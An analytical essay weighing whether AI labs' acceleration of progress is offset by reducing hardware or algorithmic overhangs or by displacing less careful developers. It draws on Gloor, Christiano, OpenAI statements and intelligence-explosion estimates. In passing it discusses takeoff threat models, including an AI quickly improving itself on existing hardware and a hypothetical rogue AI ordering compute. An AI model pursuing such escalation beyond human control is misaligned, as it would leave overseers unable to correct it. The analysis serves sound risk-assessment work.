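# Overhang reduction and the displacement of less careful developers as offsets in judging AI labs

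## What an acceleration cost is, and what could offset it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, say that AI could do enormous harm and that part of their purpose is to prevent it. They worry about catastrophic risk, which is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An obvious objection to these labs is that building more capable AI brings dangerous AI closer and leaves everyone less time to prepare. The risk a lab adds by shortening that time is its acceleration cost.

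People who defend such labs often subtract two things from that cost. Overhang reduction is the claim that progress made now uses up a backlog of unused hardware or methods that would otherwise make AI jump forward suddenly later. Displacement is the claim that a careful lab replaces less careful developers, so that more of the dangerous work is done carefully. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an online essay, presents related ideas. It treats as plausible, though not established, that the hardware backlog is smaller now than it will be later and that today's labs are unusually cautious compared with those that come after.

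### How a careful lab can raise risk

A lab speeds up AI most directly by spending money. It buys chips, hires researchers and trains larger models, and when the models sell, the revenue helps pay for the next round. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, describes this loop at OpenAI and Anthropic, where early success attracted investment, customers and talented staff, which led to more success.

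Even a lab that tests every model scrupulously can also speed up AI progress by finding new methods, releasing work that other developers learn from, and provoking competitors to do more. Newman thinks Chinese developers rely substantially on American models, either by generating training data with them or by concentrating on areas where those models have already succeeded. He suggests that progress in China might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Google invented the key technologies behind modern AI, but OpenAI's success in selling them as ChatGPT caught it by surprise, and it has since put a massive effort into its own Gemini models.

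The size of these effects depends on what would have happened if the lab had not existed or had not acted. If a lab releases a new kind of model three months before a rival would have, the release brought that model forward by three months, however impressive it seemed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab, so every estimate of an acceleration cost rests partly on judgement.

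A lab might change timelines, takeoff or both. Timelines are how long it takes until AI of some stated, very high capability exists. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a current estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, if nobody slows down. A lab can make timelines shorter and takeoff slower at the same time, and overhang reduction depends on it doing both.

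Lost time matters only for what people would have done with it. Gan argues that extra months help only if safety researchers use them to make models less dangerous. Their research covers getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, working out what happens inside them, and testing them. In Gan's numerical scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from its models every 2.9 months. The scenario starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff, and one extra halving, achieved before the takeoff and lasting throughout it, would lower that to about 50 percent. Losing those months would do great harm in this scenario, but its numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. As Gan says, nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. The size of an acceleration cost therefore depends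 on two unknowns, how many months the lab took away and how much safety research would have reduced the danger in each.

### Small, partly repaid, or good on balance

People who defend a lab tend to shift between three claims: that the acceleration cost is small, that the lab's activity offsets part of it, and that the activity is good on balance. These claims need different evidence, and an argument for one does not establish the next.

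A claim that a lab's acceleration cost was small is a claim about what would have happened without the lab. Perhaps a rival was weeks behind, or the lab's budget was a tiny share of the industry's total. Either would be a good reason to think the lab did little damage, but neither shows that any lost time is recovered later. In overhang reduction, the same activity speeds up progress and uses up the backlog, so a lab that barely moved the frontier also barely reduced the overhang. Someone who says that a lab's spending was too small to matter, and also that it usefully reduced the overhang, needs to explain how both can be true. Displacement doesn't have this problem, because a lab that replaced a rival's work one for one could make the work safer without adding to the overall pace.

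If a lab brings dangerous AI forward by a year and progress later runs four months slower as a result, dangerous AI still arrives eight months early. Defenders answer that the later months are worth more, since people can prepare better when they can study AI close to the dangerous kind. They may be right, but that claim needs its own support, because evidence that some slowdown will occur doesn't show that later months are worth more.

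Showing that a lab is good on balance requires counting all its benefits and harms, including benefits unrelated to either offset. Someone could reach that verdict while conceding a large risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Considering the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. His argument is that the benefits justify the danger, which a reader could accept while thinking both offsets worthless. Rejecting the ethics of that argument is also compatible with believing that building sooner makes takeoff gentler.

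### Where "overhang" comes from

An overhang is a backlog of unused inputs or methods that would let capabilities rise quickly once somebody used them. Newman's example is the World Wide Web, which went very quickly from an obscure technical standard to a household name. Homes and offices already had computers, many of those computers had modems, and telephone lines ran everywhere, so only a small piece was missing.

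A compute overhang, or hardware overhang, is such a backlog in computing hardware ("compute" is shorthand for chips and the data centres and electricity that run them). Newman notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that developers could easily repurpose them for training language models. An algorithmic overhang is a backlog of better methods that nobody has yet found or applied. It can build up for years, and most of the gains can then come quickly once someone looks for them. Both kinds of overhang can build up together. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof describes a temporary cap on training runs during which chips keep improving and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so that progress "snaps back" when the cap lifts.

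The idea entered the debate about AI risk through the question of when human-level AI would arrive. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a familiar forecast that affordable hardware would match the human brain within a few decades, the software would follow within another two, and human-level AI would therefore exist before 2060. They asked what happens if the software comes late. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their conference talk, gives the reasoning. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they will need more hardware before they can run many more copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough for human-level AI. Once someone finds the missing insight, they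 can run many copies at once, or much faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that early AI would bring a softer takeoff and late AI a sharp one.

He also drew a practical lesson that is recognisably the overhang-reduction argument. He wrote that anyone who expects a late, sharp takeoff should try to remove the software obstacles now, or else get a different, hardware-limited route to machine intelligence going earlier. He thought removing the software obstacles was presumably very hard, and he called the whole argument "maybe not too deep".

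Salamon (2011) repeated the core of the overhang argument in a short essay on AI progress: if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware by the time the software is ready to run AIs at far more than human speed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then included the idea in a general model of takeoff, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Adding hardware is likely to be one of the easier ways to improve a system, since a project might increase its hardware by orders of magnitude just by buying more. A comment on the book's reading-group guide asked why, if more hardware is cheap and useful, the project would not have bought it before reaching human level. This remains a serious difficulty for the argument.

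### Several meanings of one word

The term "overhang" had a fairly clear definition in early usage. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by a forecasting group, uses it to describe a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Usage later drifted, and after hearing researchers use the phrase in several ways, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) to persuade people to drop it or define it each time.

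When Stein-Perlman asked friends what "overhang" meant, they most often answered that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considers this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim is meaningful only with an assumption about how good the methods are. One commenter disagreed, and thought it well worth asking whether the field is one or two easy insights away from reaching human-level AI with far less compute than the largest training runs already use.

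Stein-Perlman's own proposed definition is that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This depends on how much hardware a lab uses and how much it could use if it chose, not on the world's total stock.

The commenter who disagreed with Stein-Perlman also proposed a sense of "overhang" that applies only after human-level AI exists. The first such system will probably use its hardware inefficiently. The overhang is the difference between what that system can do and what a better design, found with AI's help, could do with the same training compute.

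For hardware, the overhang reduction argument relies on the sense of "overhang" that concerns training runs. If the largest runs already use most of the hardware anyone could assemble, nobody can leap ahead by suddenly multiplying the budget, and a lab that spends more today helps narrow the gap between the hardware used and the hardware available. The AI Impacts sense can also support the argument, because an early system that needs a great deal of hardware cannot be run in thousands of copies at once. The fact that enough hardware exists does not support the argument, since it could be true whether or not today's spending makes a later jump smaller.

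The argument is less straightforward for methods. Finding an improvement now removes it from the later backlog. But the LessWrong wiki entry *Computing Overhang* defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. By that definition, a discovery that shrinks an algorithmic overhang can create a compute overhang.

Overhang in the sense of inefficient first systems may even count against building early. The commenter who suggested this sense thought that shorter timelines would straightforwardly make the overhang smaller, but that seems doubtful, because a system built early, with crude methods and a huge number of chips, ought to leave more room for redesign. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page in the online supplement to their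 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are replying to the argument for racing ahead that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used in 2023. They say that an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power might be smart enough to discover the algorithms and chip designs that soon yield a thousand faster AIs.

Displacement concerns who does the work, so it doesn't require an overhang in any of these senses. Spare hardware still affects it, because it can let rivals scale up quickly, both to fill the gap a careful lab leaves and to respond to its advances.

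The newer phrase "capability overhang" refers to something largely unrelated. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the distance between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. As evidence, the company reports that heavy users of one paid plan use seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it slightly differently, as the gap between what the systems can do and the value people, businesses and countries get from them. In both, the remedy is for people to make better use of AI. That could have great economic value, but it would not show that the next model will bring a smaller jump in capability.

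### The account in words

A single lab's net effect on risk begins with the time lost, meaning the months by which its own spending and discoveries bring dangerous AI closer, valued at the preparation those months would have allowed. Two offsets reduce this total. The first is the value of any time regained because the lab used up a backlog and later progress runs slower. The second is the risk the lab removes by displacing rivals, which depends on how much of their work really disappears and how much more safely the lab does it. Extra racing adds to the total when rivals respond to the lab by spending more or testing less. These responses count only as racing, because including them in the time lost as well would count them twice. If the total is above zero, the lab has added risk, and any case for it has to rest on something other than these two offsets.

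## How building AI sooner is supposed to prevent a sudden jump later

The argument that a lab can slow takeoff by building AI sooner depends mostly on how spending and chip prices change over time. Training runs can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more computation. Spending can rise very fast for a few years, but it can't do so forever. Chips get cheaper more slowly and keep getting cheaper for much longer. If spending reaches its limit before AI becomes dangerous, AI will move through the dangerous period at the slower pace of chip improvement.

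### From rising budgets to cheaper chips

Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, opposes this argument but explains it using two phases. In the "ramp-up" phase, the largest training runs grow both because developers are willing to pay more and because computation gets cheaper. In the "ramped up" phase, the runs already cost as much as the leading developer will pay, so they grow only as hardware gets cheaper and, to a small extent, as the world economy grows. According to the argument, a lab that trains larger models now helps move the world through the ramp-up by using new chips as they become available, making the easy improvements, and bringing spending closer to its limit. After that, no developer can leap ahead just by multiplying its budget.

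Suppose, as an invented example, that the largest training run today costs $1 billion and nobody will ever pay more than $100 billion. Spending triples every year until it reaches that limit, and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. While spending is rising, the computation used in the largest run grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 20 months. Spending reaches the limit after a little over four years, and a tenfold increase then takes more than eight years. The table compares this with a world where spending stays flat for ten years before it starts tripling every year.

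| Computation that very capable AI needs | Arrival if spending rises now | Last tenfold increase takes | Arrival if spending is flat for ten years | Last tenfold increase takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 times today's largest run | 2.5 years | 20 months | 10.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 3,200 times today's largest run | 12.5 years | 8.3 years | 13.9 years | 20 months |

If very capable AI needs 3,200 times today's computation, ten years of restraint delay it by less than a year and a half, because chips get cheaper in the meantime and the late surge in spending makes up for most of the lost time. Restraint also makes the final approach to that level five times faster. A lab that started the ramp-up a year early wouldn't make very capable AI arrive any sooner, because once spending is at its limit, the largest training run is whatever $100 billion buys that year. Under these conditions,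 the argument for building sooner is very strong.

If very capable AI needs only 30 times today's computation, the same restraint delays it by eight years and also slows the final approach. Starting the ramp-up a year early brings AI about ten months closer, and that time is never recovered. The argument therefore depends on very capable AI needing a lot of computation. Gloor likewise concludes that if very capable AI arrives during the ramp-up, faster progress now mainly shortens timelines and affects takeoff only slightly, if at all, because developers can still spend much more.

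The example simplifies a lot. It leaves out better methods, which reduce the computation needed, and it assumes that the labs don't affect how quickly chips get cheaper. It also assumes that spending would surge after a long delay just as it would have earlier. Past pauses and other technologies provide some evidence about that last assumption.

Gloor thinks people who use the argument have two options. They can be confident that the ramp-up will end before very capable AI arrives, which Gloor considers overconfident. Or they can accept that AI arriving during the ramp-up would probably end in ruin, but believe that the gains in other scenarios outweigh this. Gloor is sceptical of that too, because slowing down too late can't be recovered from, while slowing down too early might still be fine.

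To support short timelines and fast takeoff, Gloor cites researcher Tom Davidson's model, which gave about a 70 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years. That figure assumed compute requirements that were, if anything, higher than those implied by public forecasts in 2023. In Davidson's model, AI does a growing share of the research on chips and methods before it can do everything, and spending surges as the value of AI becomes obvious. Growth can therefore speed up towards the end, when the two-phase argument expects it to slow down.

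Gloor accepts that the argument may have been right in the past. If somebody had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years before it came out, AI would now be further along, but safety researchers would have had something useful to study for all that time. Gloor finds it plausible that we would prefer that world. But nobody expected a system like GPT-3 to be dangerous, whereas the current ramp-up might lead to dangerous AI.

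### OpenAI's version, and two reconstructions of it

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by Sam Altman about artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman sorted possible futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought short timelines with slow takeoff were "the safest quadrant", because short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and seemed likely to produce a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

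The rest of the statement explains why OpenAI wanted a slow takeoff. A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening and put regulation in place, and developers could learn from weaker systems instead of having one chance to get things right. But OpenAI also wrote that AI able to accelerate its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages to go fast even if the transition started slowly. So in 2023 the company already recognised a cause of fast takeoff that doesn't depend on unused chips.

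The statement explains only briefly how short timelines would reduce the overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to fill in the argument, though its authors had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and didn't fully accept the case. They argue that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one and more likely if timelines are short, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, and that people could get through such a takeoff safely. They concede that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, so the case depends on short timelines making takeoff slower.

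The essay gives several reasons to think they would. A new computing technology or a large influx of capital could suddenly increase the supply of compute later. A ban on large training runs would directly create an overhang. Coordination also seemed easier in 2023, when the few frontier labs were all Western and AI development took so much compute that it was obvious who was doing it. The coordination argument is separate from the hardware argument, and part of it is out of date. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) already includes the Chinese company DeepSeek among four leading labs.

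The essay concludes that a leading lab might do better to use up all the available overhang, even if this shortens timelines. It says this is most likely to be right if timelines shorten only moderately or takeoff can become much longer as a result. One commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another compared two hypothetical worlds. If fast takeoff is possible and alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) is hard, acceleration might lower humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration might raise it from 5 percent to 50. Someone who found both worlds equally likely would then favour acceleration. But this result depends almost entirely on assuming that the first world is nearly hopeless anyway. If careful preparation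 could give people a 30 percent chance there, acceleration could reduce their chance of survival by much more.

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reconstructs a version of this argument that relies more on methods than on money. Alexander hadn't asked OpenAI and was guessing from debates he had heard. Using IQ as a rough shorthand, he argues that people could probably deal with an AI of IQ 200, and might learn a lot from it, but perhaps not with one of IQ 1000, so they should want as long as possible between the two. If researchers do a lot of work now, they will find most of the easy improvements, and after that only more compute will help. Compute grows slowly and visibly, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to gather $1 billion, and people would notice a rogue AI placing an order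 that size. If researchers do little now, an AI of IQ 200 could find the missed improvements itself and quickly reach IQ 1000 on the hardware it already has.

This version depends on developers running short of new methods, whereas Gloor's two phases depend on them running short of money. A shortage of methods seems harder to count on, because budget limits can be at least partly foreseen, while nobody knows how many easy improvements remain, and each one can create a new hardware backlog.

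Alexander thinks this argument and others like it work only if losing time now really does gain time later, if a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and if everyone involved does their part when the stakes rise. He doubts all three. Safety researchers told him they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models, and one said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has calculated how much more the later time must be worth to break even.

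Alexander also points out that wanting gradual change isn't by itself a reason to go fast. Someone who wanted society to adapt would release one model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. To justify that pace, OpenAI has to argue that waiting would let a danger build up.

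### Thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the overhang argument on the grounds that AI capabilities might grow quickly even if compute grows slowly. They think intelligence is probably subject to threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from a human point of view but quick by the standards of evolution, and the change from pre-industrial to industrial civilisation was faster still. Both happened too quickly for other animals to adapt in any meaningful way. Likewise, a training run only slightly larger than the last one might produce a system with a new kind of ability, such as redesigning its own hardware and methods.

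The comparison is a good reason not to assume that smooth inputs have smooth effects, but it doesn't show where the thresholds for AI are or how long AI takes to cross one. Slow growth in compute would still help after AI crosses a threshold. In the invented example, the largest run grows about 1.3-fold in the year after the crossing if spending has reached its limit, and fourfold if it hasn't. So thresholds weaken the overhang argument without refuting it, unless the system just past the threshold can already speed things up by itself.

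Yudkowsky and Soares also make an objection that doesn't depend on thresholds. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that robustly cares about what its makers want. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think confronting humanity with smarter and smarter AIs as fast as possible is a great way to develop the missing engineering discipline. If they are right, a slower takeoff is worth much less than OpenAI supposed, because people still couldn't solve the problem in the extra months.

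### What happens to the chips after training

The same chips can often both train a model and run it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the bottleneck is the computing power needed to build an AI, then once training ends, a large amount of hardware is free to run copies of it.

Suppose a lab uses 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips perform about 1.16 × 10^20 operations a second. Suppose also that the model has one trillion active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 operations, for each token. The training chips can therefore produce about 58 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model works at 50 tokens a second, the chips can run about 1.2 million copies at once.

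The real number could be much lower, because chips tend to run less efficiently when generating text than when training, and long tasks take up extra memory. A tenfold reduction would still leave more than 100,000 copies, all available as soon as training ended.

A more expensive model doesn't generally mean that a lab can run fewer copies on the chips that trained it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of training data, and running the model takes about 2 per parameter for each token it produces. The number of parameters therefore cancels out, and the number of copies is three times the number of training tokens, divided by the length of training in seconds and by each copy's speed in tokens per second. If a lab trains a model ten times larger on the same data in the same 100 days, it needs ten times as many chips, but each copy also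 needs ten times as much computation, so the chips still run 1.2 million copies. If the lab also uses more data, as labs usually do with larger models, it can run more copies.

So the high training requirements that the two-phase argument depends on don't by themselves make the finished AI scarce in the way Sandberg assumed in 2010. Modern systems could be that scarce if they had to reason at enormous length over each task.

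A defender can reply that the lab was probably already running many copies of its previous model. If the new model is only slightly better, the world has gone from a million good workers to a million slightly better ones, which is hardly a jump. I think this reply is right when progress is continuous. It is much weaker if the new model is the first that can do AI research unaided, because the lab then goes from having no such researchers to having a very large number of them.

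### A jump with no idle chips

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving the methods for building AI, with no additional hardware. The paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts with about the same amount of labour as the calculation above: 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a million-fold gain might mean 1,000 times more copies that think four times faster and are much more capable. That would turn the 30,000 AIs into 30 million superintelligent researchers working at 120 times human speed. The paper estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten. It describes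 its model as extremely basic and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers.

If something like this is possible, using every chip as it arrives gives little protection against a sudden jump, because better methods would get far more out of chips already in use.

The main reason to doubt that automated researchers would cause a sudden jump would also support the overhang argument. AI research depends on experiments, which use chips, so a million automated researchers might end up waiting for the same machines. Progress would then slow towards the pace at which new hardware arrives.

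Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection using a standard economic formula in which the pace of progress depends on cognitive labour, compute, and ρ, a measure of how well one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, unlimited labour on fixed compute can speed up progress only so far. If the two inputs have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's pace. An estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing gives a ceiling of about six times, and −0.2 gives about 30. Estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times.

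Forethought thinks compute limits AI research less than these estimates suggest. The economic studies typically observe roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. More efficient methods would also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. The note uses a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which implies that compute would hardly slow the early stages. It tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better methods) within a year on existing hardware.

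Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute in AI labs. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the labs' mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. In their baseline model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute fairly easily. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

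These results point in opposite directions, and the data are too thin to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, one per lab per year, and Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong. Forethought gives another reason to doubt that estimate. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, yet progress in methods doesn't seem to have slowed. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also calls the empirical evidence shaky, notes that some innovations depend on scale, so fast software progress may be hard to get without larger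 training runs.

The most recent estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), which models AI research with chips and human staff held fixed. It separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Otherwise, progress is limited either by the tasks that still need humans or by having to spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort yields 3.45 doublings of capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 of efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute that automated researchers need for experiments, so the overall chance is presumably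 lower.

Labs' own reports show that research automation is well under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80 percent of the code at the company, up from less than 5 percent before a preview of its coding tool came out. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said there was at least a 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark says that progress will speed up in coming years.

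Agent hours and lines of code measure activity, and it's hard to know how much progress that activity produces. OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its metrics. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that meaningful progress in methods tends to go along with access to compute. He nonetheless strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

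The overhang argument depends heavily on how much the supply of chips limits the speed of AI research. If research can't go much faster without more chips, takeoff would be slower in a world that has already reached its spending limit. If research can go much faster without them, takeoff may be fast even if few chips are idle, and a lab that speeds up progress now mostly makes takeoff come sooner. The evidence so far doesn't settle which is true.

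### Altman's chip drive

In the two-phase argument, the slow phase is slow because chips get cheaper only gradually. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The newsletter article *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argued that expanding the supply of compute would increase the overhang that Altman, writing a year earlier, had claimed to worry about. It predicted that he wouldn't raise the money, but noted that even 1 percent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead and say that the rush to build more hardware showed it to be hollow.

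Spending since then has been very large. OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data centre campus in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). By November, OpenAI had signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion and Anthropic had signed contracts worth $671.5 billion, at face value and including optional amounts, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI has also designed its own chip for running models, which Friar, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, presents as one part of a single system stretching from data centres to consumer products.

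The invented example shows why the chip supply matters so much. Suppose the labs' spending makes the computation a dollar buys double every two years instead of every two and a half. In the case where very capable AI needs 3,200 times today's computation, it would arrive after 10 years instead of 12.5, and the last tenfold increase in computation would take about 6 years instead of 8.3. Timelines would be shorter and takeoff faster, so the shorter timelines could not be defended as a trade for slower takeoff.

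Altman's conduct is evidence about how seriously he took the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Someone could consistently want labs to use existing chips and the world to make fewer new ones, which is roughly what the 2023 reasoning recommends.

The best reply on Altman's behalf is that chips don't build up into a backlog if developers use them as they arrive. If every new chip is immediately used to train or run the latest models, the hardware in use grows along with the hardware available, and developers see the effects of each increase before the next one comes. By this reasoning, the dangerous case is one where people make chips for other purposes for decades and then suddenly discover how to use them for AI. There is some evidence that labs do keep their chips busy. In August 2026 OpenAI imposed new security restrictions on its Astra model, and in the training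 workloads it analysed, the computing power assigned to that class of models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

This reply deals with idle chips, but takeoff can be fast without them. If factories make far more chips each year and labs use them all immediately, no chips pile up, yet AI still improves very quickly. Altman originally argued for short timelines because they would make takeoff slower, and a larger supply of chips tends to make it faster whether or not any sit unused.

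Chips that are already in use can also be reassigned. The same episode at OpenAI shows how easily a lab can move computing power from one model to another, and a data centre that answers customers' questions this month could train a much larger model or run automated researchers the next. If an overhang is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, as Stein-Perlman proposed, then chips that serve customers still count partly towards it. Losing customers and breaking contracts would make the switch expensive, but perhaps not expensive enough to stop a lab that thought it was close to a decisive advance.

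The reply also doesn't explain when the ramp-up is supposed to end. The two-phase argument depends on a limit to spending, but commercial success keeps raising the amount investors will pay. The contracts give little sign that the limit is close, although they cover several years and many uses and so don't show what the largest possible training run would cost.

OpenAI's case for speed has since changed. Pachocki writes that the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular. Pachocki also doubts that any lab can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. By the 2023 reasoning, an overhang would build up if labs slowed training while chip deliveries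 continued. Labs could avoid this by also buying fewer chips, or by committing the new ones to other work in a way that is hard to reverse.

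## Weighing a year lost now against time regained later

If building AI sooner does slow progress later, the time regained still has to be worth enough to make up for the time lost. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's team training language models on human feedback, suggested a simple way to compare the two in February 2023. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), in which the AI safety company Conjecture argued against speeding up AI in the name of safety.

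### Christiano's sum

Christiano imagined something that makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would. He found it very plausible that this brings the end point only half a year closer. The other half year is regained because progress also depends on slower processes. Investors raise their spending gradually, chips improve, people train for the field, and companies build products. More impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a year. Losing a year now and regaining half a year later breaks even if people value later time twice as much.

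Call r the recovery share, the part of each year of acceleration that comes back as slower progress later. Call w the late-time weight, which is how much a year close to dangerous AI is worth for safety compared with a year now. Then, counted in present years:

Net value per year of acceleration = r × w − 1

If accelerating AI development loses one year now and regains a fraction r of a year later, and a later year is worth w times as much as a present one, the net value in present years is r × w − 1. Acceleration therefore breaks even when r × w = 1. If half the lost time comes back (r = 0.5), a later year has to be worth two present ones to break even, and if only a fifth comes back (r = 0.2), it has to be worth five.

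| | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | +1 |
| r = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +4 |
| r = 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +3 | +7 |

Christiano used the break-even numbers only as an illustration. He thought faster progress in 2023 was probably net negative, though less bad than it would seem if the offset were ignored. In the formula, that means r × w is probably below 1. He called it "a really strong bet" that some of the lost time would be regained, but he offered no measurements to support the figure of one half.

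The formula simplifies by treating all time as either "now" or "late". Some of the regained time may come soon, when it is worth little more than the time lost. If six months of a lost year are regained and three of them come soon, the other three must be three times as valuable as present time to make up for the loss.

### When the sign changed

Christiano thought acceleration probably went from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. Like Gloor, he thought the world would probably be better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. He guessed that AI would then have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018. Developers would already have made the easy improvements and moved to bigger training runs, so further growth would have been slower and people would have had longer to respond to the danger. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years, so half of the lost time would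 again have been regained.

Conjecture replied that it largely agreed, but put the turning point at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or some similar event that made scaled-up language models the dominant approach. It also doubted that the field was bound to adopt that approach. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers might have continued with other approaches, some of them safer. If that is right, early acceleration changed the field's direction as well as its timing, and the formula misses part of the harm.

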